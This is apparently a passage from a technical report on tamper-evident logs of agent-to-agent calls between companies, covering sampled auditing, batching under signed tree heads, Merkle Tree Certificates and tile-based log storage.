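Digests make each entry small, but the medium load is still 2 billion entries a day. Engineers who record traffic at that volume usually sample it. Sampling can mean that a company logs only some of its calls, or that it logs a digest of every call and an auditor opens only some of the payloads.

If the supplier logs one call in 100, there is a 99% chance that the $9,400 quote has no entry, and the supplier can't create one later with the right date. If the supplier instead logs the digest of every call and an auditor opens one payload in 100, the auditor will probably skip the quote, but the log still has the quote's digest under a tree head that predates the dispute. When the inflated invoice arrives, anyone who kept the payload and salt can check them against that digest.

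Logging full events for a sample of calls can also take more space than logging bare digests of them all. At the medium load, full 10 kB events for 1% of calls take 200 GB a day, while digests of all the calls take 64 GB. The main benefits of sampling are that the logs take in about 230 entries a second instead of 23,000, and that the companies can discard 99% of their payloads.

### What a sample will catch

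Suppose that k calls are bad and that each call has probability p of selection, independently of the others. The sample misses any one bad call with probability 1 − p and misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

```
chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

| Bad calls | 1 in 10,000 sampled | 1% sampled | 10% sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% | 65% |
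| 100 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If each call is logged with probability p, it takes about 3/p bad calls to have a 95% chance of logging at least one. Sampling is therefore good at finding repeated faults. If a bug overcharged customers on one call in 1,000 at a service with five million calls a day, a 1% sample would pick up about 50 bad calls on the first day. Sampling is nearly useless for catching a one-time error, such as an agent sending $9,400 to the wrong account. Even for the overcharging bug, 99% of the affected customers would have no log entry for their own call.

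The formula also assumes that each bad call is sampled independently. Many systems instead sample whole tasks, keeping all of a task's calls or none. If the 300 bad calls belonged to 30 tasks, k would be 30, and a 1% sample would catch the problem only 26% of the time.

Google's Chrome browser audits certificate logs by checking a very small sample of signed certificate timestamps. A log returns one of these timestamps when it accepts a certificate, as a promise to add the certificate. Browsers check the signature, but checking with the log that the certificate was added would reveal which sites the user visits. *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes a design in which Chrome sends a random fraction of timestamps to Google, which checks them against the logs. Sending only a fraction avoids overwhelming Google's server. Replying to Lehmkuhl (2024), *Questions about SCT Auditing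 in Chrome*, Thompson gave the rate as 1 in 10,000. The audits had found timestamps for unlogged certificates, most recently when the Sabre 2025h1 log missed its deadline for adding them.

A one-in-10,000 chance of an audit is enough for that job because a faulty log usually affects many certificates, and millions of browsers receive them. If 30,000 connections each had that chance of an audit, the chance of catching at least one bad timestamp would be 95%. Someone who used one bad certificate against one person would almost certainly escape detection. Joe DeBlasio, another Chrome engineer, told Lehmkuhl that the audits work for unintended misbehaviour but not against a targeted attack. A price quote from an agent is closer to the targeted case because it is sent only once, to one counterparty.

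Chrome also limits what an audit discloses. In a 2023 reply to *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (Wang, 2022), DeBlasio explained that browsers on the default setting first make a lookup that hides which timestamp they hold. They upload the certificate only if Google should have a record of the timestamp but doesn't. An auditor of agent calls could similarly compare digests first and ask for payloads only where that comparison finds a problem.

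### How tracing systems sample

In OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does, a trace is the record of one request's path through several services. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second, and the medium load has more than 11,000 calls a second. *Sampling* says that in busy systems, a sample of 1% or less commonly represents the rest very accurately. The purpose of sampling is to spend less on monitoring when most requests succeed.

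Head sampling decides as early as possible which traces to keep, for example by choosing 5% of them before anyone knows how the requests will turn out. Tail sampling waits until most or all of a trace has arrived, so it can keep every trace that contains an error. It has to store all that data while it waits, which OpenTelemetry warns can take dozens or even hundreds of machines.

Tail sampling decides which calls to log after their outcomes are known, so a company could keep failed orders and drop routine stock checks. But it would also let the supplier drop any calls that embarrassed it. Even a supplier that kept every failed call might not log the disputed quote, because the software would record the call as successful despite the wrong price.

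OpenTelemetry advises against sampling where regulation prohibits dropping data, unless the unsampled data can go to cheap storage. *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability*, from MLflow, an open-source toolkit for machine-learning teams, recommends keeping every trace of language models and agents.

### Getting both sides to pick the same calls

Sampling works much less well when two companies do it independently, because few calls are logged by both. If the manufacturer and the supplier each log a random 1% of their calls, the chance that both log a given call is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. At the medium load, the two companies would write a total of 20 million entries a day, but only 100,000 calls would be logged by both. The other 19.8 million entries could not be checked against a matching entry in the other company's log.

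Both sides can instead compute the decision from an identifier that travels with the call. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specifies a way to do this. Each trace has an identifier whose last 56 bits are random, and those bits give a number R. Each participant turns its own sampling rate p into a threshold T and keeps the call if R is at least T:

```
T = (1 − p) × 2^56

for p = 1%, T ≈ fd70a400000000 in hexadecimal

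identifier ends in fe21b07c93d45a:  above T, both sides log the call
identifier ends in 7c05e9a1f2386d:  below T, neither side logs it
```

The rates don't have to match. If the supplier samples 10% and the manufacturer 1%, the supplier's threshold is lower, so it logs every call that the manufacturer logs. In OpenTelemetry's example, three services sample at 100%, 10% and 0.1%, and one trace in 1,000 is complete. If each service sampled independently, only one in 10,000 would be.

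This works among services that one company runs, because none of them has a reason to avoid the sample. Between companies, whoever starts the call picks the identifier. If the manufacturer's agent is about to place an order that the manufacturer may later want to deny, it can generate identifiers until R falls below T, which keeps the order out of the sample. At a 1% sampling rate, 99 out of 100 random identifiers meet that condition.

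Keeping the threshold secret doesn't solve this. Goldberg and Rexford (2007), in *Security Vulnerabilities and Solutions for Packet Sampling*, studied networks that hash each packet of data and sample those whose hashes fall in a secret range. A sender who wants to avoid the sample picks a range of the same size at random and sends only packets whose hashes fall inside it. With 2% sampling, the sender's range has a 96% chance of missing the secret one entirely, in which case none of the packets are sampled. Finding each suitable packet takes at most 228 tries with 99% probability, which is a trivial amount of computing.

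Goldberg and Rexford recommend mixing a secret key into the hash so that the sender can't predict the result. Zseby also recommends a secret input in a 2009 internet standard on packet selection, and adds that all the observers have to change it at about the same time. In a network, the observers hold the key and the sender doesn't, but in the valve dispute the observers are the manufacturer and the supplier, who are also the parties who might cheat. If only an outside auditor held the key, neither company could predict which calls would be selected, so both would have to log everything.

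The companies could also generate the identifier together. The manufacturer would send a hash of a random number, the supplier would reply with another random number, and the manufacturer would then reveal the first. Hashing the two numbers together would give an identifier that neither side could choose. But this adds a round trip to the call, and the manufacturer could still abandon the call and start again if it didn't like the result. The supplier would have to treat abandoned calls as suspicious, or log them all.

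### Drawing the sample after the tree head is signed

Most of these difficulties go away if the companies log every digest first and draw the sample afterwards. The log operator signs a tree head, and witnesses cosign it. Then, at a time that the companies agreed in advance, a public randomness service publishes a number that nobody could have predicted. Anyone can use it to work out which entries the auditor should open:

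```
open entry i if SHA-256(random number ‖ root hash ‖ i)
is in the lowest 1% of possible values
```

The supplier must then hand over the payload and salt for each selected entry. It couldn't have known which entries would be selected when it logged them, and it can no longer change them. Goldberg and Rexford note that independent random selection still works against someone who knows every earlier selection.

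The witnesses have to cosign the root hash before the random number comes out. Otherwise, if the supplier ran the log, it could wait for the number and then add dummy entries until the root hash produced a convenient sample. The supplier's signature alone wouldn't rule this out, because the supplier could backdate it.

The auditor also has to count a missing payload as a failed check, or the supplier could delete incriminating payloads and claim to have lost them. This is harsh on a supplier whose disk really did fail, but suppliers can reduce that risk by keeping backups until after the draw.

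The number of payloads an auditor must open to find a bad entry depends on the share of entries that are bad and hardly at all on the size of the log. If one entry in 1,000 is bad, opening 2,995 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the log has 5 million entries or a billion. A single bad entry in a billion would almost certainly escape a random audit of that size, but the company it harmed knows which call to complain about, and the log has that call's digest to check it against.

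The companies can also use the draw to choose which payloads to keep for longer. Suppose they keep every payload for 90 days, to allow for late invoices and complaints, and then keep only the selected 1% for the rest of the year. At the medium load, they would hold about 1.9 petabytes between them instead of 7.3. This works only where the law allows early deletion, and a dispute that began after 90 days would depend on whether the other company had kept its copy.

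An auditor's sample cannot include a call that neither side logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because its recorder cannot capture actions that bypass it. If only one side omitted a call, the auditor could find the omission by sampling the other side's log and requesting the matching entry.

### Logging only the important calls

Instead of drawing at random, a company could log the calls that matter and ignore the rest. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes rules for this. SCITT is an IETF design in which companies register signed statements with a transparency service, and Emirdag's draft, which expired in October 2026, adapts it to agents. It requires one record for every "material action". An action is material if it does at least one of five things:

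- transfers money or financial instruments
- creates, changes or ends a legal obligation
- accesses, changes or sends regulated data
- produces a decision that materially affects someone's rights or interests
- commits a change to an outside system that nobody can easily undo

In the valve purchase, these tests could leave out the quote that the companies later disagree about. The manufacturer has to log its acceptance because it forms a contract, but the supplier could omit its quote by arguing that it created no obligation until the manufacturer accepted it. Emirdag also advises treating any autonomous action with externally observable consequences as material, which would cover nearly every inter-agent call and leave little to filter out.

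In practice, the operator decides what is material. Its software captures the action and signs the record before the independent custodian that runs the transparency service receives it. The custodian rejects a record if its sequence number skips ahead, and Emirdag treats such a gap as evidence of suppression. This check can detect a record that the operator dropped after numbering it, but not an action that the software never classed as material, because that action never got a number and so leaves no gap.

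*Agent Flight Recorder* suggests, as future work, running the gateway for an agent's calls in hardware that can prove which software it is running. If that software included the rule for what to log, the other company could check the rule too. More simply, the companies could agree in their contract to log every call to certain tools, such as those for orders and refunds, and to let either side mark any other call as material in the request itself.

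*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The requirement applies from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 for those under Annex I, such as AI in medical devices.

Filtering by importance may not shrink the log much. Logging only the calls that write data, which make up nearly a third of Atlassian's traffic, would cut the small load from 10 million entries a day to a little over 3 million. But it would lose every read, including the stock checks and price requests that explain why an agent placed an order.

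Importance is more useful for deciding which payloads to open. Lehmkuhl suggested that Chrome's engineers do something similar, because their audits rarely reach less popular websites. Raising the rate to 1 in 2,500 for the 5% of page visits that go to such sites would make audits of those visits four times as likely and add about 15% to the cost. An auditor of agent calls could open every large payment, 1% of orders and one stock check in 10,000. The log entries would then have to show at least the name of the tool, not just a digest.

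## Batching entries under one signed tree head

Logs collect entries for a short time, add them to the tree together as a batch, and sign one new tree head for the whole batch. Signing after every entry would produce 23,148 tree heads a second at the medium load, and the log would have to send each one to readers and witnesses.

### From submission to proof

Suppose the supplier submits the digest of its $9,400 quote at 14:02:07.4 to a log that closes a batch every second, on the second. The log then does the following:

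1. It accepts the digest after checking its size and who sent it.
2. It queues the digest with everything else that has arrived since 14:02:07.0.
3. At 14:02:08.0 it closes the queue and gives each entry the next free position.
4. It hashes the entries into the tree, computes the new root and saves the result.
5. It signs one tree head.
6. It publishes the tree head.
7. It sends the supplier the quote's position, the tree head and an inclusion proof.

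If steps 3 to 7 take 0.2 seconds, the supplier has its proof 0.8 seconds after submitting the quote.

Only one process at a time can assign positions. If two servers assigned position 5,000,001 to different entries, the log would have two different trees of the same size, and signing both would look exactly like a deliberate split view. The log also has to save the entries before it signs the tree head. If it signed first and then crashed, readers could have a tree head for entries that nobody can produce.

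Hashing costs very little. A batch of b entries needs b leaf hashes and about b node hashes, because a binary tree has about as many nodes above its leaves as it has leaves. Joining the batch to the existing tree takes at most about one more hash per level, so for a log of n entries:

```
hashes per batch ≈ 2b + log2(n)
cost per entry   ≈ 2 hashes + (fixed cost of a tree head ÷ b)
```

The fixed work for each batch consists of the signature, the log2(n) joining hashes and publishing the tree head. It is the same for one entry as for a million. If a single log took the whole medium load in one-second batches, each signature would cover 23,148 entries. Each batch would need about 46,000 hashes, or about 23 milliseconds on a laptop that computes two million a second. At the large load, hashing one second's entries would take that laptop more than two seconds, so the log would have to split the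 work.

Batching reduces the number of signatures much less when logs are small. If 10,000 companies split the medium load of 2 billion entries a day evenly and each closed a batch every second, they would sign 864 million tree heads a day. Closing a batch once a minute would cut that to 14.4 million.

Batching doesn't necessarily save space. In a log of a billion entries, an inclusion proof takes 960 bytes, while an ordinary digital signature takes 64 bytes. Sigstore tells users of Rekor v2 to save the proof they receive when they upload an entry and discourages them from computing it later from the log's files.

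### How long an entry waits

Entries arrive throughout the interval between batches, T, so on average they wait for half of it:

```
average integration delay = T/2 + hashing + storage + publication
longest integration delay = T   + hashing + storage + publication
```

Sunlight, a certificate log design, adds pooled submissions to its tree every second. According to its announcement, *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, requests take about 700 milliseconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most. A submission waits an average of 500 milliseconds for the next batch, so everything else takes about 200. Waiting for witnesses to cosign the tree head would make requests take longer.

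The average wait understates the delay for an agent that needs each proof before making its next call. Each proof arrives just after a batch closes, so the agent's next entry tends to arrive early in a new batch and wait for most of it. Suppose a purchasing agent makes ten calls in a row, each taking 0.3 seconds, and the log closes a batch every second and returns proofs 0.2 seconds later. The agent gets a proof at 0.2 seconds, finishes its next call at 0.5, and waits until 1.2 for the next proof. At one call per second, the ten calls take about ten seconds instead of three. With ten-second batches, they would take about 100 seconds.

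The agent could avoid nearly all of that delay by waiting only for the proof that covers its final order. Calls that don't depend on each other can also share a batch. For example, a manufacturer asking five suppliers for a price could log all five requests together. Sigstore similarly suggests that clients with several files to sign should sign them in parallel.

### An immediate promise or a later proof

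The original certificate logs respond immediately with a signed promise to add the certificate. Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) gives the deadline as 24 hours. This deadline is called the maximum merge delay, where "merge delay" is the certificate logs' term for integration delay. The certificate authority can continue working while the log catches up, which helps when the log is overloaded or recovering from an incident.

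Sunlight and Rekor v2 reply only after adding the entry to the log. Sunlight still returns a signed certificate timestamp, for compatibility with browsers, but includes the entry's position in it. Rekor v2 takes a few seconds and returns an inclusion proof. Sigstore argues that the delay is worth it because batching lets the log handle more requests and makes witnessing possible.

The two kinds of log fail differently. If a log signs 20,000 promises and then loses its queue in a disk failure, the operator will break all of them unless the submitters resend their entries, which they may not know to do. In *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, McPherrin warns that a certificate log that misses its maximum merge delay can lose browsers' trust. That hurts everyone who relies on the log, including those whose entries were added on time. *sunlight* (jdeblasio), a request from Chrome's side to change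 the Sunlight specification, calls promises for certificates that never reach the tree one of the greatest risks to individual logs.

If a log replies only after including an entry, losing its queue breaks no promises, and submitters who get no reply can try again. But submitters get nothing during an outage, and McPherrin notes that certificate authorities need working logs to keep issuing certificates. Retrying can also create duplicates if the log added the entry but the reply got lost. The log can prevent this by checking for a recent entry with the same digest and returning its position.

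Broken promises to add entries would be harder to punish in logs of agent calls. Browser makers can stop accepting a certificate log, but nobody has that power over a supplier's log of its own sales. If the supplier promised to log the manufacturer's acceptance and never did, the manufacturer could use the signed promise to show that the log had received the digest, but not where the acceptance came in the sequence. The two companies would need to agree by contract what a missed deadline means, and 24 hours would be a very long deadline. A log that took the whole medium load and used the full 24 hours would have 2 billion entries waiting to be added.

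Promises also remove much of the benefit of batching, because the log has to sign one for every entry. Sunlight likewise signs a timestamp for each certificate. Rekor v2 avoids these per-entry signatures by returning a proof under the shared tree head. It no longer supplies a signed timestamp, so Sigstore's clients get one from a separate service.

An entry's position in the log is weaker evidence that it was added than an inclusion proof is. The Sunlight request explains that early drafts of the specification relied on the position in the log's reply to rule out any merge delay. Then somebody noticed that a log can compute an entry's future position without having added it. An agent should therefore check the inclusion proof against the signed tree head before it treats an entry as logged.

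Certificate logs are moving away from their original design. Let's Encrypt (2025), a nonprofit certificate authority, announced that it would stop writing to its logs of that design in November 2025 and shut them down in February 2026, leaving only its newer logs.

### What batching cost in a test with agents

*Agent Flight Recorder*, which the researchers published in September 2026, includes measurements of batching for agent actions. Its prototype closes a batch after every 100 events. It builds a separate tree for each batch instead of one that keeps growing, and links the batches in a chain:

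```
R(t) = hash(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))
```

M(t) is the root of the tree for batch t. The recorder publishes a value, R(t), to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so that the two sides of a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on a log operator or witness. Publishing the value this way is called anchoring.

If someone removes a whole batch, the next link no longer matches. But checking that one published value leads to another requires the root of every batch in between. For two values a year apart, with a batch every second, that is 31.5 million roots, or about a gigabyte. A consistency proof in a single growing tree would need a few dozen hashes.

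The main tests used synthetic workloads of up to 10,000 tool calls, covering eight kinds of tool, on one Apple computer. The researchers added one layer at a time and ran each configuration 30 times. At 10,000 calls, the time to record one event was:

| Configuration | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs |
| Structured record in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs |
| Plus hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs |
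| Plus batches of 100 | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms |
| Plus signed blockchain transaction | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms |

The median hardly changes in the last two rows because only one event in 100 closes a batch. That event has to wait while the recorder builds the tree and, in the last row, prepares and signs a transaction. A 30-millisecond wait adds 300 microseconds per event when averaged over the batch, so the average time per event is about 350 microseconds, or seven times the median.

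Much of this looks avoidable. A tree over 100 events needs about 200 hashes, which fast code could compute in a tenth of a millisecond, so the 4-millisecond spike probably comes mostly from the Python prototype. The 30 milliseconds doesn't include sending the transaction over the network, but a production system could submit it in the background. Even the longer spike is much shorter than many calls to another company's agent.

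The researchers also replayed five real traces of SWE-agent, a coding agent, fixing software bugs. The full system added about 14 microseconds to a median of 2.4 microseconds. The traces are weak evidence about calls between companies, because they had only 38 events in total, less than half a batch, and none involved one agent delegating work to another.

Larger batches are cheaper to publish but leave events exposed for longer. The researchers measured the computing charge for 100 transactions on a test network. From that they projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 events, arriving one a second, on Ethereum's main blockchain and on a cheaper network built on top of it:

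| Batch size | Exposure window | Transactions | Main blockchain | Cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 s | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 s | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 s | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 500 s | 200 | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 s | 100 | $689 | $0.23 |

The exposure window is the time a batch takes to fill, during which an attacker who has broken into the computer could rewrite the batch's entries. The prices assume fixed fees and $2,500 per ether, and both can change a lot.

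Fixed-size batches suit a steady stream of events, but real traffic varies, so a log should close batches on a timer, perhaps with a maximum size as well. At the medium load, batches of 100 would need 20 million transactions a day and cost about $46,000 on the cheaper network. A single log that closed a batch every second would need 86,400 transactions a day and cost about $200. An agent that made 20 calls a day would take five days to fill a batch of 100, and its first call would be exposed the whole time.

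The researchers also tampered with events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. With only the hash chain, the checks caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last event, which had no later event to expose the change. With batching, they caught all ten. But 10,000 events divide evenly into batches of 100, so even the last event was in a closed batch, and the result doesn't apply to events in an open one. Detecting a second, forked version of the log also required the anchored values.

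If the recorder drops an event before closing the batch, nobody can detect the omission from the log alone. An operator can also delay anchoring on purpose, which only an outside observer would notice. If the blockchain is unavailable, agents keep working and the exposure window grows. The researchers didn't test a witnessed log for comparison, and they accept that one may be cheaper and simpler for companies that already agree on an auditor.

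### Merkle Tree Certificates

Website certificates could soon depend on batching at a much larger scale, because signatures that can resist quantum computers are large. Cloudflare gives a signature size of 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44, one of the best standardised schemes, and a typical secure connection to a website involves five signatures. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes that each certificate authority keep its own log of certificates, sign the tree, and give each website an inclusion proof in place of an individual signature.

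The authority runs one signing job for each batch. It signs the new tree head, then the one or two subtrees (smaller trees within the log) that cover the new entries. For example, if the log has five entries (positions 0 to 4) and a batch adds eight, one subtree covers positions 4 to 7 and the other 8 to 12. A proof for position 10 needs three hashes to reach the top of its subtree, or four in total to reach the root of the whole log.

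The difference grows with the log, because the length of a subtree proof depends on the size of the batch, not the size of the log. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a large authority signing every two seconds would have about 2,500 certificates in each batch, with proofs of 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. In a log of agent calls with 23,148 entries per batch, each proof would take 15 hashes, or 480 bytes.

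Batching also allows slower signing hardware. In *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a set of slides from Chrome's network security team, DeBlasio (2025) points out that it is "no big deal" if the device holding the certificate authority's key is very slow. A company could likewise keep its log's signing key in slow, well-protected hardware, since the device would sign only a few times per batch.

These certificates still carry the signatures on the subtree. To leave those out too, the authority marks a tree head as a landmark at regular intervals, for instance every hour, and browsers download the landmark hashes in the background. A website then sends only a proof that its certificate is under a landmark the browser already has. With 4.4 million certificates an hour, the proof takes 23 hashes, or 736 bytes, which is less than a third the size of one ML-DSA-44 signature. If certificates last a week,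 the browser has to store at most 338 hashes per authority, or about 11 kB.

A new certificate can't use this method until the next landmark, and a browser that hasn't updated can't check it. Websites therefore need the larger, signed version as a fallback.

Cloudflare and Chrome have tested landmarks on real traffic. *MTC experiment early results*, Valenta's slides for an IETF working group, describes a test with 1,000 domains on Cloudflare's network and half the installations of recent Chrome beta versions. Certificates lasted seven days, Cloudflare set a landmark every hour, and the largest proof was 512 bytes. The median connection time was 105 milliseconds, against 116 with conventional certificates, and the 90th percentile was 348 milliseconds, against 380. Between about 0.5% and 1.5% of clients had outdated landmarks, which Valenta considers an upper bound.

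The experiment shows that ordinary browsers and servers can use proofs from large batches, but it didn't measure how quickly a log can add entries. It used only the landmark version and backed every new certificate with a conventional one. DeBlasio's plan for the experiment had no outside witnesses or copies of the log, so it didn't test the wait for cosignatures either.

Deployment is getting close. IETF's *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)* lists the draft's eighth numbered revision, dated November 1, 2026. Cloudflare plans to issue these certificates in production in the first quarter of 2027 (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Google (2026) plans to invite established log operators to help launch public certificates of this kind in the same quarter. ISRG, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, is aiming for a production-ready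 system in 2027.

Companies that deal with each other often could use landmarks too. If the manufacturer and the supplier exchanged and checked one tree head an hour, either could later prove to the other that any older call was logged, using a short list of hashes and no new signature. That would work well for audits and invoices, but an hour is far too long to wait when an agent is about to place an order.

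### Choosing the interval

With 0.2 seconds for hashing, storage and publication, the choices look like this:

| Interval | Average delay | Tree heads a day per log | Entries per batch, one log with the medium load | Entries per batch, 10,000 equal logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.7 s | 86,400 | 23,148 | 2.3 |
| 10 seconds | 5.2 s | 8,640 | 231,481 | 23 |
| 1 minute | 30.2 s | 1,440 | 1.39 million | 139 |
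| 1 hour | 30 min | 24 | 83.3 million | 8,333 |

Until a published tree head covers an entry, the log operator can change, move or drop it, and no later proof will reveal this. The number of uncovered entries at any moment is the arrival rate multiplied by the average delay before coverage. At the medium load, this is about 16,000 entries with one-second batches and about 700,000 with one-minute batches.

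How much the batching interval matters depends on how soon somebody might want to change an entry. In the valve purchase, the inflated invoice came three weeks after the quote, so even hourly batches would probably have put the quote under a signed tree head before the dispute. The case is harder for the buyer who cut its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 in the middle of a negotiation. If the new limit and the agent's acceptance were in the same batch, the log operator could have swapped their order before signing. The interval should therefore be shorter than the time in which the order of events could matter, which can be seconds when two agents negotiate.

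A log also can't usefully close batches faster than it can finish them. Benjamin and colleagues recommend that an authority run one signing job at a time and start the next when the previous one ends. If signing and collecting cosignatures took three seconds, the log would close a batch every three seconds, whatever its timer was set to. A burst of traffic would then make the batches larger, but unfinished jobs wouldn't pile up.

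A batch interval of one second seems reasonable for a busy service, and about ten seconds for a company that logs a few calls a second. An agent could wait for the proof before it commits money, but carry on without one after checking stock. A company that can't accept a ten-second wait for its orders could use a shared log, where other companies' entries would help fill the one-second batches.

The log should publish on schedule even when no entries have arrived, by re-signing the unchanged tree head with a new timestamp. Otherwise the manufacturer can't tell whether the supplier had no entries to log that minute or is holding a batch open while it decides what to include.

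## Storing and serving the log as tiles

After a log signs a tree head, readers need the entries and the hashes for their proofs. In the valve dispute, an auditor may want an inclusion proof for one quote, or every entry the supplier logged that week. Older certificate logs serve both from a database. Newer logs publish the whole tree as ordinary files, and readers work out the proofs themselves.

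### The database that tiles replaced

Many of the older logs run on Trillian, which Google launched in 2016. According to Transparency.dev, when a reader asks for an inclusion proof, a Trillian server works out which hashes the proof needs, looks them up and sends them. The next reader probably wants a different entry or has a different tree head, so the server has to repeat the work. A web cache helps little because it only reuses saved responses for identical requests.

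Requests for entries have the same problem because readers can ask for any range. *Optimizing RFC 6962 CT Log Data Acquisition Efficiency* (Yang, 2026) reports that the ranges requested from TrustAsia, a certificate authority that runs logs, vary so much that its caches rarely have the right response. The server has to query the database and compress the response again for each request, and readers wait longer as the log grows.

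Let's Encrypt had similar trouble on a larger scale. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that each of its log databases held 7 to 10 terabytes, and that a test log failed when it reached the database software's 16-terabyte limit. Clients trying to read a whole log repeatedly overloaded the database. Let's Encrypt could prevent this by limiting how fast clients read, but then monitors took longer to find bad certificates.

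### How the tree becomes files

The replacement is a file layout called tlog-tiles, which cuts the tree into tiles that each span eight levels. The file for a full tile contains only the tile's bottom row, which has 2^8, or 256, hashes of 32 bytes each, totaling 8,192 bytes. Readers compute the tile's higher hashes from that row, and computing its root takes 255 hash operations.

Tiles at level 0 contain leaf hashes. Each hash in a level 1 tile is the root of a full level 0 tile, so it covers 256 entries, and each hash at level 2 covers 65,536. The entries are in separate files called entry bundles, also in groups of 256, with the same numbering as the level 0 tiles. Tessera's *layout* (2025), part of Google's library for building these logs, uses file names like these:

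```
checkpoint                     the latest tree head
tile/0/x001/x234/067           level 0, tile 1,234,067
tile/entries/x001/x234/067     the 256 entries under that tile
tile/0/x001/x234/067.p/8       the same tile when it had only 8 hashes
```

Splitting the number into groups of three digits keeps millions of files from ending up in one folder.

A full tile never changes. Its leaf hashes are final because the log only adds entries at the end, and a higher tile gets a new hash only when the tile below is full. *tiles* (2026), Let's Encrypt's code for this layout, appends a hash only when that hash will be permanent. Anyone can therefore keep a copy of a full tile indefinitely, including a content delivery network (a commercial service with caches around the world). Readers don't have to trust these copies, because a root computed from an altered hash wouldn't match the signed tree head.

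### One proof from a log of a billion entries

A log of exactly a billion entries has these tiles:

| Level | Entries under each hash | Full tiles | Last, partial tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,906,250 | none |
| 1 | 256 | 15,258 | 202 hashes |
| 2 | 65,536 | 59 | 154 hashes |
| 3 | 16,777,216 | none | 59 hashes |

Including partial tiles, there are 15,259 files at level 1, 60 at level 2 and one at the top. The files at all levels contain about 32.1 GB of hashes, or 32.13 bytes per entry, because each level has 1/256 as many hashes as the one below. Storing every hash in the tree would take about 64 bytes per entry.

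Suppose the supplier's quote is at position 123,456,789. Dividing by 256 over and over gives the tile at each level, and the remainder gives the place in that tile, counting from zero:

```
123,456,789 ÷ 256 = 482,253, remainder 21    tile/0/x482/253
    482,253 ÷ 256 =   1,883, remainder 205   tile/1/x001/883
      1,883 ÷ 256 =       7, remainder 91    tile/2/007
          7 ÷ 256 =       0, remainder 7     tile/3/000.p/59
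```

The auditor's software can work out all four file names before it downloads anything, so it can request the files in parallel. In the level 0 tile, the quote's leaf hash is number 21, and its neighbour, number 20, is the first hash of the proof. The software computes the second by hashing numbers 22 and 23 together. The eighth covers numbers 128 to 255. The tile's root should then match hash 205 in the level 1 tile, where the same steps give eight more hashes.

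The level 2 tile gives another eight hashes and the top tile gives five, making 29. The proof needs 30, and the last hash covers the right-hand branch of the tree, from position 536,870,912 onwards. That branch ends in the partial tiles at levels 1 and 2, so the software has to download those too. It can reuse them for other proofs under the same tree head.

The six files total about 38 kB, while a Trillian server would have sent a 960-byte proof. *The Sunlight CT log* (Valsorda, 2023) estimates at most five tiles, or 40 kB, for a log of 33 billion entries, counting one tile per level. The reader also has to compute about 1,200 hashes, which takes a laptop less than a millisecond.

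The extra download seems worth accepting to avoid needing a database. It shrinks when a reader wants many proofs, because the proofs share tiles. An auditor who opened 2,995 random entries in this log would need about 47 MB of tiles. Tiles also give readers some privacy. A request for a proof identifies one entry, but a request for a level 0 tile shows only that the reader is interested in one of 256 entries. If a cache already has the tile, the log operator may not see the request.

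### Partial tiles at the growing edge

If the next batch has 100 entries, the log starts a new level 0 tile and saves it as `tile/0/x003/x906/250.p/100`, with a matching entry bundle. After another 100 entries, it writes a second version ending in `.p/200`. The next 56 entries fill the tile, and the log saves it without a suffix and adds its root to the last tile at level 1. Each partial version has its own name, so the log never has to change a file that a cache may have copied. Only the tree head keeps the same name when it changes. C2SP's *The Static Certificate Transparency API*, the specification for certificate logs that use tiles, advises against caching the tree head for more than a few seconds.

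The same specification requires a log to provide the partial tiles for every tree head it has published, but lets the log delete them once the full tile exists. A reader who wants a partial tile should therefore request the full one at the same time, in case the partial one has been deleted.

Deleting partial tiles matters most for small logs. If 10,000 companies shared the medium load evenly and each closed a batch every second, each log would need about 110 batches to fill a tile and would write a partial tile for nearly every batch. Each log would write about 350 MB of partial hash tiles a day, but only 6.4 MB of full ones. Ten-second batches would cut the 350 MB to about 35 MB. Sunlight includes a tool that deletes partial tiles that a full tile has replaced.

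To avoid downloading the same entries repeatedly, C2SP advises a monitor that follows a growing log to check each tree head with the partial hash tile and wait until the entry bundle is full before downloading it. A log that gets 200 entries a day would take more than a day to fill a bundle, so the specification also requires monitors to limit how long they wait.

### Sunlight and the Static CT API

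Valsorda designed Sunlight around tiles, and its reading interface became the Static CT API, a version of the tile layout for certificates. Certificate authorities submit certificates as RFC 6962 describes and get back the same kind of signed timestamp, so neither they nor browsers had to change their software. Monitors had to change theirs because the log serves files instead of answering requests for entries and proofs.

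One of those old requests let a reader send the hash of a certificate's entry and get a proof back. A set of files can't answer it, and a reader with only the hash would need a copy of the whole tree to find the right tile. That is why the signed timestamp includes the entry's position, in an 8-byte field. In an example reply in Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, the field decodes as:

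```
00                  type of field: position in the log
00 05               length: 5 bytes
00 14 a3 c5 05      position 346,277,125
```

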